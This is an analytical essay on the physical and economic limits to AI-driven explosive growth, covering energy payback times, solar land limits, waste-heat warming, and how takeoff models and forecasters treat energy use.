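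Davidson and Hadshar also guess that limited resources will not stop explosive growth, because people have always got around shortages through greater efficiency, substitutes and better mining. One reader of their essay objected that scarce land kept most people near subsistence for most of human history. The objection is fair, but it applies less to oil than to land, because early farmers had no other source of food, while an automated economy could switch from oil to electricity and keep growing at roughly half the speed.

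### Chips, customers and work that machines cannot do

Production of computer chips could be harder to expand than production of steel or power. The most advanced chip factories take years to build and depend on lithography machines that only one company makes. Binder replies that chips are a small part of what a growing economy needs. At the maximum growth rate, data centres make up 0.5% of output and all electronics about 6%. Firms could start more factories at once to make up for long construction times, and use less advanced chips for some work.

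Binder's reply is convincing about cost but less convincing about time. Even if society could afford ten times as many lithography machines, their manufacturer would still need to train AI systems in very specialised work, and hundreds of its suppliers would need to expand. Binder concedes that a chip shortage may not show up in his tables because they include chipmaking in a larger sector. Such a shortage would probably slow growth more in the first years of the explosion than in later ones. It would also hold back energy demand in those first years, because there would be fewer data centres to power and fewer AI systems to run the factories.

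Another doubt is whether people would buy all this output, since they can use only so many cars and houses. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At the growth rates in his first table, output would grow tenfold in about four years with full reinvestment and about seven with Ramsey saving. Demand for ordinary goods could therefore absorb the output for several years, if people who had lost their wages still had money to spend.

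After that, Binder expects competition to become the reason for further growth, because countries and firms that consumed their output would fall behind those that invested it. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the second's capacity after two years. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, also covers the argument that competition makes restraint unstable. The argument is plausible for rival great powers, which have often spent heavily on weapons, but weaker for countries that feel safe or could agree on limits and verify them.

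Some work might also remain beyond machines. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. This is a useful answer to the argument that weak links would limit growth, but it assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining task. If that task required years of training, production would run short of workers much sooner. Even a twentyfold expansion would require energy supply to double more than four times if production methods stayed the same.

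### Possible growth and likely growth

Shortages of chips, equipment or customers would slow both output and energy use. These objections give no reason to expect factories to multiply while energy use keeps growing by 1.3% a year. They concern whether an industrial explosion will happen at all, and Binder's calculations do little to answer that question. In his repost of the interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) thinks the calculations show that an explosion is possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood".

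Binder is right that a maximum growth rate is not a forecast. A similar calculation would show that today's economy could invest far more than people choose to. He also assumes that the hardest technical problem, building AI systems and robots that can do nearly all industrial work at a reasonable cost, has already been solved. He accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

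If machines could do all industrial work, existing production methods would allow growth far above 30% a year, so a sceptic of such growth would need to explain why people would leave so much of that capacity unused. Low saving could explain it, especially in an economy without fossil fuels. Strict regulation could too, although Binder expects at least one country to allow the robots. A forecast for energy therefore depends first on whether full automation arrives, and then on how much of the resulting output people reinvest in machines.

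## How payback time, land and waste heat limit energy growth

Binder's estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow mostly assume production methods that industry already uses. Better technology could allow faster growth, so the lasting limits have to come from physics. Every power source takes energy to build, and the time it needs to generate that much energy, called its payback time, limits how fast energy use can grow. The Earth's fixed supply of land and sunlight, and the warming caused by releasing too much heat, limit how long that growth can continue.

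### Payback time as a speed limit

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. Suppose a group of solar farms produces power P and has a payback time of T years. Each additional unit of power then costs T units of energy. If the owners use all their output to build more farms, power grows at the rate

dP/dt = P / T

This is exponential growth at a continuous rate of 1/T a year, so power doubles every 0.69 × T years. Real growth would be slower, because people need energy for other things, equipment wears out and construction takes time. If the owners put only a share s of their output into new farms, the rate falls to s/T.

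For today's solar farms, T is around one year. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) estimates 0.5 to 1.2 years for large American installations, with a benchmark of 0.6. These figures describe a typical 2023 system with silicon panels that turn to follow the sun, according to NREL's fact sheet on its study, *Updated Life Cycle Assessment of U.S. Utility PV Systems*. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives about one year, depending on location. Part 4 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates 1.6 years for an economy that runs entirely on solar electricity.

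| Payback time | Fastest possible doubling | Share of output needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 years (NREL's benchmark) | 5 months | 16% |
| 1 year (Fraunhofer ISE) | 8 months | 26% |
| 1.6 years (Binder, all-solar economy) | 13 months | 41% |

Payback studies commonly count a solar farm's electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy that ordinary power stations would use to generate it. This shortens the payback time if the panel factories burn fuel for heat, because each unit of electricity then counts as two or three units of heat. This method doesn't apply to an economy without fuel, so the longest of the three estimates is the safest guide to how fast such an economy could grow.

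Even that estimate, a payback time of 1.6 years, permits growth of about 90% a year. Payback time alone would rule out 30% growth only if it exceeded 3.8 years. But to grow 30% a year with a payback time of 1.6 years, an energy system would have to use two-fifths of its output for its own expansion, leaving much less for the robots, factories and data centres it is meant to power.

### Why energy takes longest to reproduce

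Binder extends the idea of payback to every sector of the economy. A steel mill contains steel, and so do the machines its suppliers use. The steel sector's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough steel to replace that steel. In an automated version of the American economy, with factories running as much as they can, the steel sector's payback time is about 18 days. Computing takes 10 days, machine tools 29, electricity 30, and oil and gas extraction 41. The two energy sectors are the slowest even though they can use energy already stored in natural fuels.

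If solar panels replace the fuels, the payback time for electricity rises from 30 days to 1.6 years, because people then have to build the equipment that collects the energy. Electricity alone would limit the economy to doubling no faster than once every 13 months. Binder's calculation for the whole economy gives about 17 months, so solar power accounts for most of the limit.

Energy limits growth less in the economy that burns fuel. That economy could double in about seven months, and unlimited free energy would shorten this only to five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth.

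### A solar grid that repays its energy in ten days

Most of the material in today's solar panels helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubled every few months would gain little from that durability, so Binder designs a solar grid that lasts one year and uses as little material as possible.

His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that machines would unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it would generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day.

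A useful grid also needs batteries for the night and cables to carry the power. If the power travels 1,000 kilometres, the payback time is 10.4 days. The panels, including extra ones to make up for losses, account for 1.8 of those days, and the batteries for 2.0. Cables, voltage converters and the transmission line account for the other 6.6, mainly because they contain a lot of aluminium, copper and steel. Putting factories next to the solar fields would reduce the total to 4.3 days.

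Better smelting could shorten the energy payback time somewhat. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making finished materials from ore and other raw materials, and at that minimum the 1,000-kilometre grid would have a payback time of 3.4 days. But the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap. Nearly all of the improvement over today's solar farms comes from using less material.

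The 10.4 days leave out the energy needed to build the factories that make the grid. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a factory spreads its energy cost over decades of production. In an economy growing at a rate λ per day, the average factory is only 1/λ days old and has made few products so far. Faster growth therefore raises the energy cost of each product, which in turn limits growth:

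1/λ = 10.4 + 154 × λ

The left side is the payback time that a growth rate of λ requires. The 154 on the right reflects how much energy went into building the factories compared with how much passes through them. It takes 16 days of operation for as much energy to pass through an aluminium smelting cell as went into building it, and 151 days for a power electronics factory. The solution is λ = 0.054 per day, which corresponds to a payback time of almost 19 days.

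| What the estimate includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The grid only | 7 days |
| The grid and its factories | 13 days |
| The grid, its factories and construction delays | 16 days |
| The grid and factories as heavy as today's, without delays | 32 days |

Delays matter because the energy spent could have built something else that would already be growing. Shipping and storage between factories would add to these delays. Binder considers delays of up to twelve days at each step of the supply chain, and across his four designs the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

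These results combine well-established physics with a grid that nobody has built. The minimum energies come from standard chemical data, and the energy industry now uses to make materials is well documented. But nobody produces this kind of panel at scale, and its thin layers would have to protect the perovskite from moisture for a year. Researchers have tested the proposed battery catalyst for only a few hundred hours, although simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%. Binder developed the design with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, and used a later version to estimate how much material the factories would need. Claude also estimated how long they would take to build. By these estimates, most of the factories would be one to six times lighter than comparable ones today, but the delivery fleet would be 19 times lighter because its vehicles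 would run continuously.

Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. Even if the grid's payback time were ten times his estimate, or a little over 100 days, it would still be much shorter than that of today's solar farms. The bigger uncertainty is whether the rest of the economy could grow as fast as the energy supply. Robots and computer chips have long supply chains, which Binder thinks may well slow growth more than energy does. His design supports the claim that energy supply could double in weeks, but it provides little evidence that other parts of the economy could grow that quickly.

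### How much sunlight the Earth has to offer

The world uses about 655 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 21 terawatts. Binder calculates that his panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. Physicist Tom Murphy's blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011) gives a similar figure of 7,000 terawatts for 20% efficient panels. The planet, including its oceans and atmosphere, absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight.

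| Limit | Doublings from today | Years at 1.3% growth | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8.2 | 440 | 190 | 22 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 12.5 | 670 | 290 | 33 |

The land figure is for electricity, while the world's 21 terawatts of energy use are mostly fuel, so there is more room for growth than the two numbers suggest. If one unit of electricity replaced three units of fuel throughout the economy, solar panels on land could support about one and a half more doublings. That would add 85 years at 1.3% growth a year, but only four years at 30%.

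Nobody would cover all the land with solar panels, because people also need farms, forests and somewhere to live. Panels producing 40 watts per square metre would need about 525,000 square kilometres to match today's energy use, slightly more than the area of Spain. Covering the whole Sahara would provide about 18 times today's energy use, a level that growth of 30% a year would reach in eleven years. People would probably be arguing over which uses of land to give up long before it ran out. Using all the sunlight the Earth absorbs is even less realistic, because it would require perfect panels and leave no light for plants.

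If Binder's grid doubled every 16 days, it would cover all the land within about four months. Growth with a doubling time measured in weeks could therefore last only a very short time on Earth.

Some materials would run short sooner than land. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, about five times today's energy use. At 30% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in six years. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it would cost more to extract, and Binder expects that engineers could design panels without caesium. Tin would run short next, at several hundred terawatts. Copper would last longer, since a grid producing 1,000 terawatts would need about 880 million of the 980 million tonnes in known reserves. These shortages would force engineers to keep changing the design, but they look much easier to overcome than a shortage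 of land.

Nuclear fusion would avoid the land problem. Fusion reactors could burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans contains 25 billion times as much energy as the world uses in a year. With so much fuel, the limit on fusion would be the heat it releases.

### How much energy use warms the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether they use it to drive a car or run a computer. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the resulting warming with a simple model of the planet's energy balance. With values for the present Earth, it gives

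warming = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

Here Q is the heat that people release, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The fourth root appears because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature.

Waste heat, Q, is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity add 2.7 watts per square metre, more than sixty times as much. Waste heat therefore has little effect on the climate today, but the effect would be large if energy use kept doubling.

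| Energy use compared with today | Heat released (W/m²) | Direct warming | Years at 1.3% growth | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1°C | 180 | 78 | 9 |
| 66 times | 2.7 | 0.8°C | 325 | 140 | 16 |
| 500 times | 20 | 6°C | 480 | 210 | 24 |
| 4,200 times | 172 | 42°C | 650 | 280 | 32 |

At 66 times today's energy use, waste heat would add as much to the planet's energy balance as greenhouse gases do now. Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C because some ecological models suggest that rapid warming of this size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 42°C of warming, large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere, and the oceans would gradually escape into space.

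The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. Standard estimates of the climate's sensitivity imply about two and a half times as much warming for each watt. Warming of 6°C would then occur at around 200 times today's energy use, which annual growth of 30% would reach in 20 years. Waste heat would become a serious problem at between 50 and 200 times today's energy use, and it would add to any warming from greenhouse gases.

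The amount of extra heat also depends on the energy source. Fossil fuels and nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is extra heat. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they absorb more of it than the ground beneath them would. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, on a planet like the Earth, perfect panels would add heat equal to at most 30% of the power they produced.

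Real panels have less of an advantage because they convert only part of the light they absorb. If a desert reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 5%, the panel absorbs 30 more units of every 100 than the sand did. If it delivers 20 units of electricity, each of those units adds 1.5 units of heat. A typical nuclear plant adds about three units of heat per unit of electricity. On dark ocean water, which reflects little light, panels would add almost no heat. Solar power could therefore raise the heat limit considerably, but how far depends on where the panels are.

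Solar farms in space could collect far more sunlight, but Balbi and Lingam point out that beaming their power to the ground would make the heat problem worse. That sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth, so all of its energy would be extra heat. It would be better to use the power in orbit and send back only the results. Nachtrieb and Smith describe company plans for data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and heat can radiate directly into space. The cooling would require large radiators, so calling it free, as they do, is too generous. A surface at 60°C radiates roughly 600 watts per square metre from each side, so a data centre using one gigawatt would need almost a square kilometre of radiators. Most factories and homes would be even harder to move into orbit than data centres.

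### Extrapolating growth until the oceans boil

Murphy uses the same physics to argue that growth in energy use must end fairly soon by historical standards. He assumes that world energy use grows by 2.3% a year, lower than his 2.9% rate for American energy use, because this conveniently gives a tenfold increase every century. According to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, an article about his later version of the argument, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 400 years and the Sun's entire output in 1,300. Waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water soon after the first 400 years.

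Murphy offers this as an argument that the growth of the past few centuries is temporary, not as a forecast, and the arithmetic strongly supports him. In his follow-up, Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he considers what a limit on energy would mean for the economy. He accepts that some work, such as law and finance, needs little energy. But people will always need food, and even a virtual world needs computers, so he thinks the energy needed per unit of output cannot shrink forever.

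The economist Noah Smith replied in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He agrees that energy use cannot grow exponentially forever, but says that economists use "long-term growth" to mean growth over a few decades, and that a limit 400 years away has almost no bearing on the next hundred. He points out that Murphy eventually concedes that life could keep improving with constant energy use, which economists would count as growth. Murphy also argued that energy can never become extremely cheap, because someone could buy all of it and halt the economy. Smith answers that air is free and equally vital, yet nobody tries to buy up the supply.

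Smith's reply about timing is convincing for growth at 2.3%, but it fails for explosive growth. A ten-thousandfold increase in energy use takes 400 years at Murphy's 2.3% a year, but would take only 35 at 30%. If energy use grew by 13 to 20% a year, as its past relationship with income would imply during explosive growth, the increase would take 50 to 75 years, so the limit would fall within the lifetime of people already alive.

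Nachtrieb and Smith make this point about AI with a simple formula:

t = k / r

Here t is the time until energy use reaches a limit, r is the growth rate of energy use, and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by today's energy use. Since k is a logarithm, even an enormous increase in the limit adds little time. For all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, k is 9.1. For the Sun's whole output, about two billion times as much, it is 30.6. At 15% growth, the world would reach the first limit in about 60 years and the second in about 200. The formula for deuterium is slightly different, because it compares the total amount of fuel with everything burned so far, but the result is similar. At the same growth rate, a supply of deuterium that could power today's world for 25 billion years would run out in about 150 years.

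By the paper's calculation, waste heat would boil the oceans after 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) notes that people could not survive on Earth that long. In Balbi and Lingam's model, warming would reach 6°C after about 41 years at this growth rate. The 67-year estimate is also slightly too long because Nachtrieb and Smith start from the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates into space, about −18°C. Starting from the average surface temperature would shorten it by about five years.

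A larger error in the other direction makes the estimate of 67 years too short. The estimate applies 15% annual growth to all energy use from the first day, but that rate describes only electricity for AI, which the paper puts at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. AI used only about 0.25% of all energy. If AI's demand grew by 15% a year from that level and all other demand grew by 2%, the oceans would take about 107 years to boil. Nachtrieb and Smith separate the two kinds of demand in a computer simulation, in which solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and deuterium runs out around 2200. But the simulation leaves out waste heat, which would have boiled the oceans decades before the deuterium ran out.

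AI's electricity use is also unlikely to grow by 15% a year for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith mention several things that could slow it, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which may help explain why the paper treats expansion into space as the obvious next step. Their formula is still useful because it shows that if energy use grows twice as fast, the world reaches each of these limits in about half the time.

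### Whether thermodynamics rules out explosive growth

The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath goes further in technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, arguing that thermodynamics would prevent explosive growth altogether. He starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. Herrmann-Pillath argues that real computers cannot reach this minimum, and that large language models are especially wasteful because they process so much data. He doubts that AI could solve the problem by designing better AI, since probably no computer can find the most efficient design. He adds that any savings would lead people to use more AI, and that faster economic growth would also require more materials. He concludes that "rapidly tightening" limits on energy will stop AI from causing explosive growth.

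Landauer's minimum is far too low to support this conclusion. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit erased. A current AI server uses about 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, enough to erase some 140 million bits at the minimum. Ordinary silicon chips will stop improving well before they reach the minimum, but even today's chips could do the work of everyone now employed using about 6% of the world's energy, if one person's daily work takes 10 million tokens.

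The argument about finding the best design is no stronger. Engineers have built better computers for decades without finding the most efficient possible one. Herrmann-Pillath is more convincing when he says that savings would lead to more use and that a faster economy would need more materials. These are good reasons to expect energy use to rise quickly, but that rise would prevent explosive growth only if energy supply could not keep up, and he does not estimate how fast supply could grow.

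*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), a mathematical model of how AI might speed up the growth of knowledge, includes heat among the barriers that would eventually slow that growth. The paper describes carbon-free energy as only a temporary remedy, because using ever more of it would still heat the atmosphere. This is true of nuclear power but less true of solar. The paper also makes a more modest claim than Herrmann-Pillath does, that heat would become the limiting factor only once AI operates on a planetary scale.

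A limit on total energy use determines when growth has to stop, but not how fast it can be before then. If energy use and output both grew by 30% a year, waste heat would match today's greenhouse effect after 16 years, when output would be 66 times its present level. After 24 years output would be 500 times as large, but the heat would be disastrous. Physical limits therefore easily allow a decade of such growth on Earth, but not a century. Payback time limits how fast energy use can grow, and today's solar technology already permits growth of well over 30% a year.

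If energy use instead kept growing by 1.3% a year, land and waste heat would not become serious problems for centuries, but output per unit of energy would have to double every 2.8 years. Iron and aluminium plants that already use only twice the thermodynamic minimum energy could manage one more doubling at most. Explosive growth would therefore reach a physical limit in basic materials within about three years, long before it would run out of land or overheat the planet if energy use rose rapidly. Beyond the materials limit, nearly all further growth would have to come from products that need very little new metal.

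## How forecasters treat energy in takeoff models

Most takeoff models have no separate input for energy. They treat power stations like any other investment, so they implicitly assume that energy supply will keep up with everything else. Some forecasters instead use energy to measure takeoff, so their forecasts show more directly whether they expect constant energy growth to continue.

### Davidson's growth report and his reply about energy

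In his 2021 report, Davidson explained growth by labour, capital and technology. In this model, power stations and pipelines are in effect part of capital, so they multiply as quickly as factories do. If energy supply grew by only 1.3% a year, energy would become a scarce input much like land, and growth would slow within a few years unless firms could easily do without it. Davidson allowed for such a limit by considering the possibility that an unanticipated bottleneck prevents explosive growth.

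A commenter on *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson's forum post presenting his findings, asked whether AI might separate economic growth from energy use, since the two seem to go together. Davidson replied that he had not studied this in depth but would expect large rises in both energy use and energy efficiency.

He suggested that AI workers could provide services with less energy than human workers, that technology would improve quickly, and that people might value new products that need very little energy, such as virtual realities. Replacing workers would probably save little energy, but there is no obvious limit to how much value new products could add.

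On the supply side, Davidson pointed to a blog post by the researcher Carl Shulman about building solar power across the world's deserts. Deserts outside the polar regions cover roughly 20 million square kilometres. They would supply about 800 terawatts, or 38 times the world's present energy use, at the 40 watts per square metre Binder expects from his panels. That would be enough for 14 years of explosive growth, with energy use rising by 30% a year.

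Davidson did not say how much of the growth would come from each source. But even if rising energy use contributed only half of 30% output growth, energy use would no longer grow at a constant rate.

### Models based on computing power

In 2023 Davidson published a takeoff model based on computing power. In it, companies buy chips and improve their algorithms, which lets them train AI systems that can do more of the work people do. The extra output then pays for more chips. The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much more computation it takes to train AI that can do everything than AI that begins to affect the economy. Energy enters the model at most as part of the price of computing.

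Holding energy growth to its normal 1.3% a year would not slow AI-driven growth at first. AI used only about 0.25% of the world's energy in 2024, and normal growth adds about five times that much every year. But AI chip production is doubling roughly every year, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If AI's energy use also doubled every year, its yearly increase would exceed the normal increase in the world's energy supply within five years, and other users would have to cut back.

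*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, builds on Davidson's approach and adds decisions about saving and investment. It calculates world output as

Y = A × T<sup>1−α−μ</sup> × K<sup>α</sup> × F<sup>μ</sup>

- T is the work that people and AI systems do.
- K is physical capital other than computers.
- F is anything in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources.
- A is the level of technology outside AI, which the model holds constant.
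- α and μ are the weights of K and F.

Users could let F stand for energy, but the formula would then probably understate the effect of a shortage. The formula's elasticity of substitution is one, so energy's share of costs would stay the same however scarce energy became.

GATE also limits computing because computers release heat:

usable computing = Q / (1 + Q / C)

Here Q is the computing capacity that people have built, and C is a ceiling of 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations a year. Epoch AI calculated the ceiling by assuming that computers could use 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives, at the theoretical maximum efficiency of conventional chips. That 1% is about 50,000 exajoules a year, or 76 times the world's current energy use, so the ceiling would affect growth only long after constant energy growth had ended.

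The ceiling is also given in operations rather than energy, and it is calculated for hardware that does about 1,600 times as many operations per joule as today's AI servers. Reaching it with today's servers would take about twenty times as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. The ceiling is therefore much too high until chips come close to their maximum efficiency.

If energy use instead grew by 1.3% a year and AI received the entire increase, each year's addition would power about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations a year on today's servers, one ten-millionth of the ceiling. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, that would still be enough to do the thinking of about 3 billion workers. Limited energy might therefore leave GATE's automation of mental work almost unchanged for some years. It would have a much larger effect on physical capital, which can grow in the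 model without using any energy.

The model leaves out AI's effect on technology in general, partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit. Epoch AI's researchers think a version that included it would probably need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials. Epoch AI also warns in the documentation that the results are not its forecasts, and that the exact numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

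### *AI 2027* and the robot economy

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depends less on new hardware. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and quickly make themselves much more capable. 80,000 Hours uses it as an example of a fast takeoff, in which 3 to 12 months of very rapid AI progress come before the industrial explosion. It uses GATE as an example of a slower takeoff, in which AI, technology and industry speed up together over 5 to 20 years.

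Energy supply hardly matters in the software stage of a fast takeoff. According to 80,000 Hours, better algorithms have let the same chips run more than three times as many AI models each year. If three years of such progress happened in one, chips that could run 10 million digital workers could run 270 million a year later. Mental work per unit of energy would then rise 27-fold in a year, while explosive economic growth requires output per unit of energy to rise 28% a year if energy growth stays constant. But people can use only so much more analysis and software before they need robots and factories to act on it.

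Energy would become important once companies mass-produced robots. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories could produce between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year if converted. At 1 kilowatt each, a billion robots running all the time would use 1 terawatt, or nearly four years' worth of normal growth in world energy use. A hundred million would use less than five months' worth. These figures leave out the energy needed to produce materials and run the factories where the robots worked. If energy use were held to its present trend, the software stage of *AI 2027* would be largely unaffected, but the robot economy would stop soon after it began.

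*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more detailed model that the *AI 2027* team has since built. Its median date for full automation of coding is roughly three to five years later than the earlier model's, mainly because the team changed how it represents the automation of AI research. The model covers AI development and not the wider economy, so an energy shortage could affect its results only by slowing the growth of computing power.

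### Why some forecasters measure takeoff in energy

Economic output is a poor measure of growth when prices change quickly. Statisticians might calculate that the same economy grew by 9% or 86% a year, depending on whose prices they use. A joule, by contrast, is a fixed unit, and most countries already publish energy statistics. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, chose energy use for a forecasting study because it wanted a broad, robust sign of extremely rapid growth that didn't require predicting how AI would change society.

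Energy statistics have problems too. In 2025, the Energy Institute changed how it counts wind and solar power, which lowered its totals for world energy use. But no such change in counting method could be mistaken for a doubling of energy use within a year or a thousandfold rise.

A more serious problem is that energy use cannot measure growth that needs little energy. If AI caused explosive growth in software and medicine while energy use rose by 1.3% a year, a forecaster who looked only at energy would conclude that no takeoff had happened. Someone who forecasts low energy use may therefore expect either slow economic growth or fast growth that needs little energy.

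Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses another physical milestone, the point at which AI systems could survive if all people died. The systems would have to keep their power plants running, repair equipment, mine quartz and make new chips. The milestone is easy to imagine and directly tests whether machines can do all the necessary physical work, but it would probably come late in a takeoff.

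### A thousandfold rise in energy use

In November 2023, Kokotajlo discussed AI timelines in writing with Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs in 4 years, while Cotra's was 13 years and Erdil's was 40. They also forecast when the energy use of "humanity or its descendants" would reach a thousand times its 2023 level. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

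Erdil's date implies that energy use grows by an average of 4.6% a year for a century and a half, more than three times the recent rate. So even Erdil, the most sceptical of the three, did not expect the growth rate to stay constant.

A thousandfold rise would also be hard to fit on Earth. It would take about 21,000 terawatts, or 3.5 times what Binder's solar panels could produce if they covered all the land. If the energy came from fusion, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 11°C of direct warming. Much of the energy use would probably have to happen in space, which the question allows.

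A reader pointed out that smooth growth to Kokotajlo's date would mean a 32-fold rise in energy use by 2027, and offered to bet against it. Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect smooth growth. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people do, in around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within three more years. Until then, he expected about the same energy use as the reader did. If energy use rose a thousandfold in those last three years, it would double every 3.6 months. That is slightly faster than the doubling time of four to eight months that Binder thinks an automated economy might reach after redesigning its methods.

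Erdil did not dispute any particular step. He generally distrusts arguments that lead to extreme conclusions, because people can tell convincing stories for and against a thousandfold rise in 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo thought detailed models and debates were a better guide. Erdil also saw a meaningful chance, though below 50%, that regulation, caution by companies and similar obstacles would keep economic growth from speeding up tenfold.

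They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Erdil would multiply the forecast time, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that unexpected delays disrupt plans with many steps, but are no reason to lower a trend extrapolated from data. This argument counts against his own energy forecast, because no trend in energy use points to a thousandfold rise by 2031, and his date depends on AGI, superintelligence and a robot economy arriving quickly, one after another.

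Another reader put the chance of energy use rising a thousandfold within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. It had risen only about tenfold in the past century, and its fastest doubling had taken nearly 20 years. A large power plant takes five to ten years to build. Known reserves of oil, gas and coal would last about 250 years at present rates of use, but only three months at a thousand times those rates. Collecting that much energy in orbit would take solar panels with about twice the area of the Moon's disc. According to a further comment, even with complete plans for an atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project would probably have needed about four years to build the factories and make the material.

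Defenders of the forecast replied that nobody expects an economy like today's to achieve this. They were thinking of a million superintelligent AI systems designing a much faster-growing economy, with a whole country following their instructions. One defender pointed out that fruit flies can double their total mass in two days, so complex things can multiply quickly.

The historical growth rate is weak evidence against such an economy, because a shortage of workers limited past construction. Limited fuel reserves would rule out fossil fuels but not solar power. The time needed to build factories and the tools for them is a better objection. Binder's calculations include the equipment needed at every stage but represent construction delays only roughly. He estimates that the first doubling of energy supply would take four to five years and later ones one to two years each, so a thousandfold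 rise (about ten doublings) would take at least 13 years after full automation. That makes 2031 look far too early, but 2177 would be very late if full automation arrived in the next few decades.

### What groups of forecasters expect

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting took part, along with ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. METR asked them:

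- whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024;
- how likely four extreme events were, covering disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within one year.

| | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress speeds up threefold | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
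| Each of the four extreme events | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The two groups came close to agreeing about AI progress once they assumed that AI had strong research abilities, but they still disagreed about its physical effects. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, but the gap between them remained. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Many superforecasters doubted this because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

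Doubling energy use in one year is a very demanding test. Output growth of 30% a year would be explosive, but energy use growing at the same rate would take 2.6 years to double. A superforecaster could therefore expect explosive growth, and an end to constant energy growth, while giving a one-year doubling less than a 0.5% chance. The sample is also tiny, and METR warns that some medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

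Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a less demanding question, *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%*. The answer is the first year in which energy use is more than 30% above its level in every earlier year. This is Erdil and Besiroglu's test for explosive growth, applied to energy instead of output. On 30 December 2024, when only 39 people had made a forecast, the median answer was August 2082. The middle half of the distribution ran from December 2040 to March 2196, with about a one in four chance that energy use would not pass this threshold before 2201.

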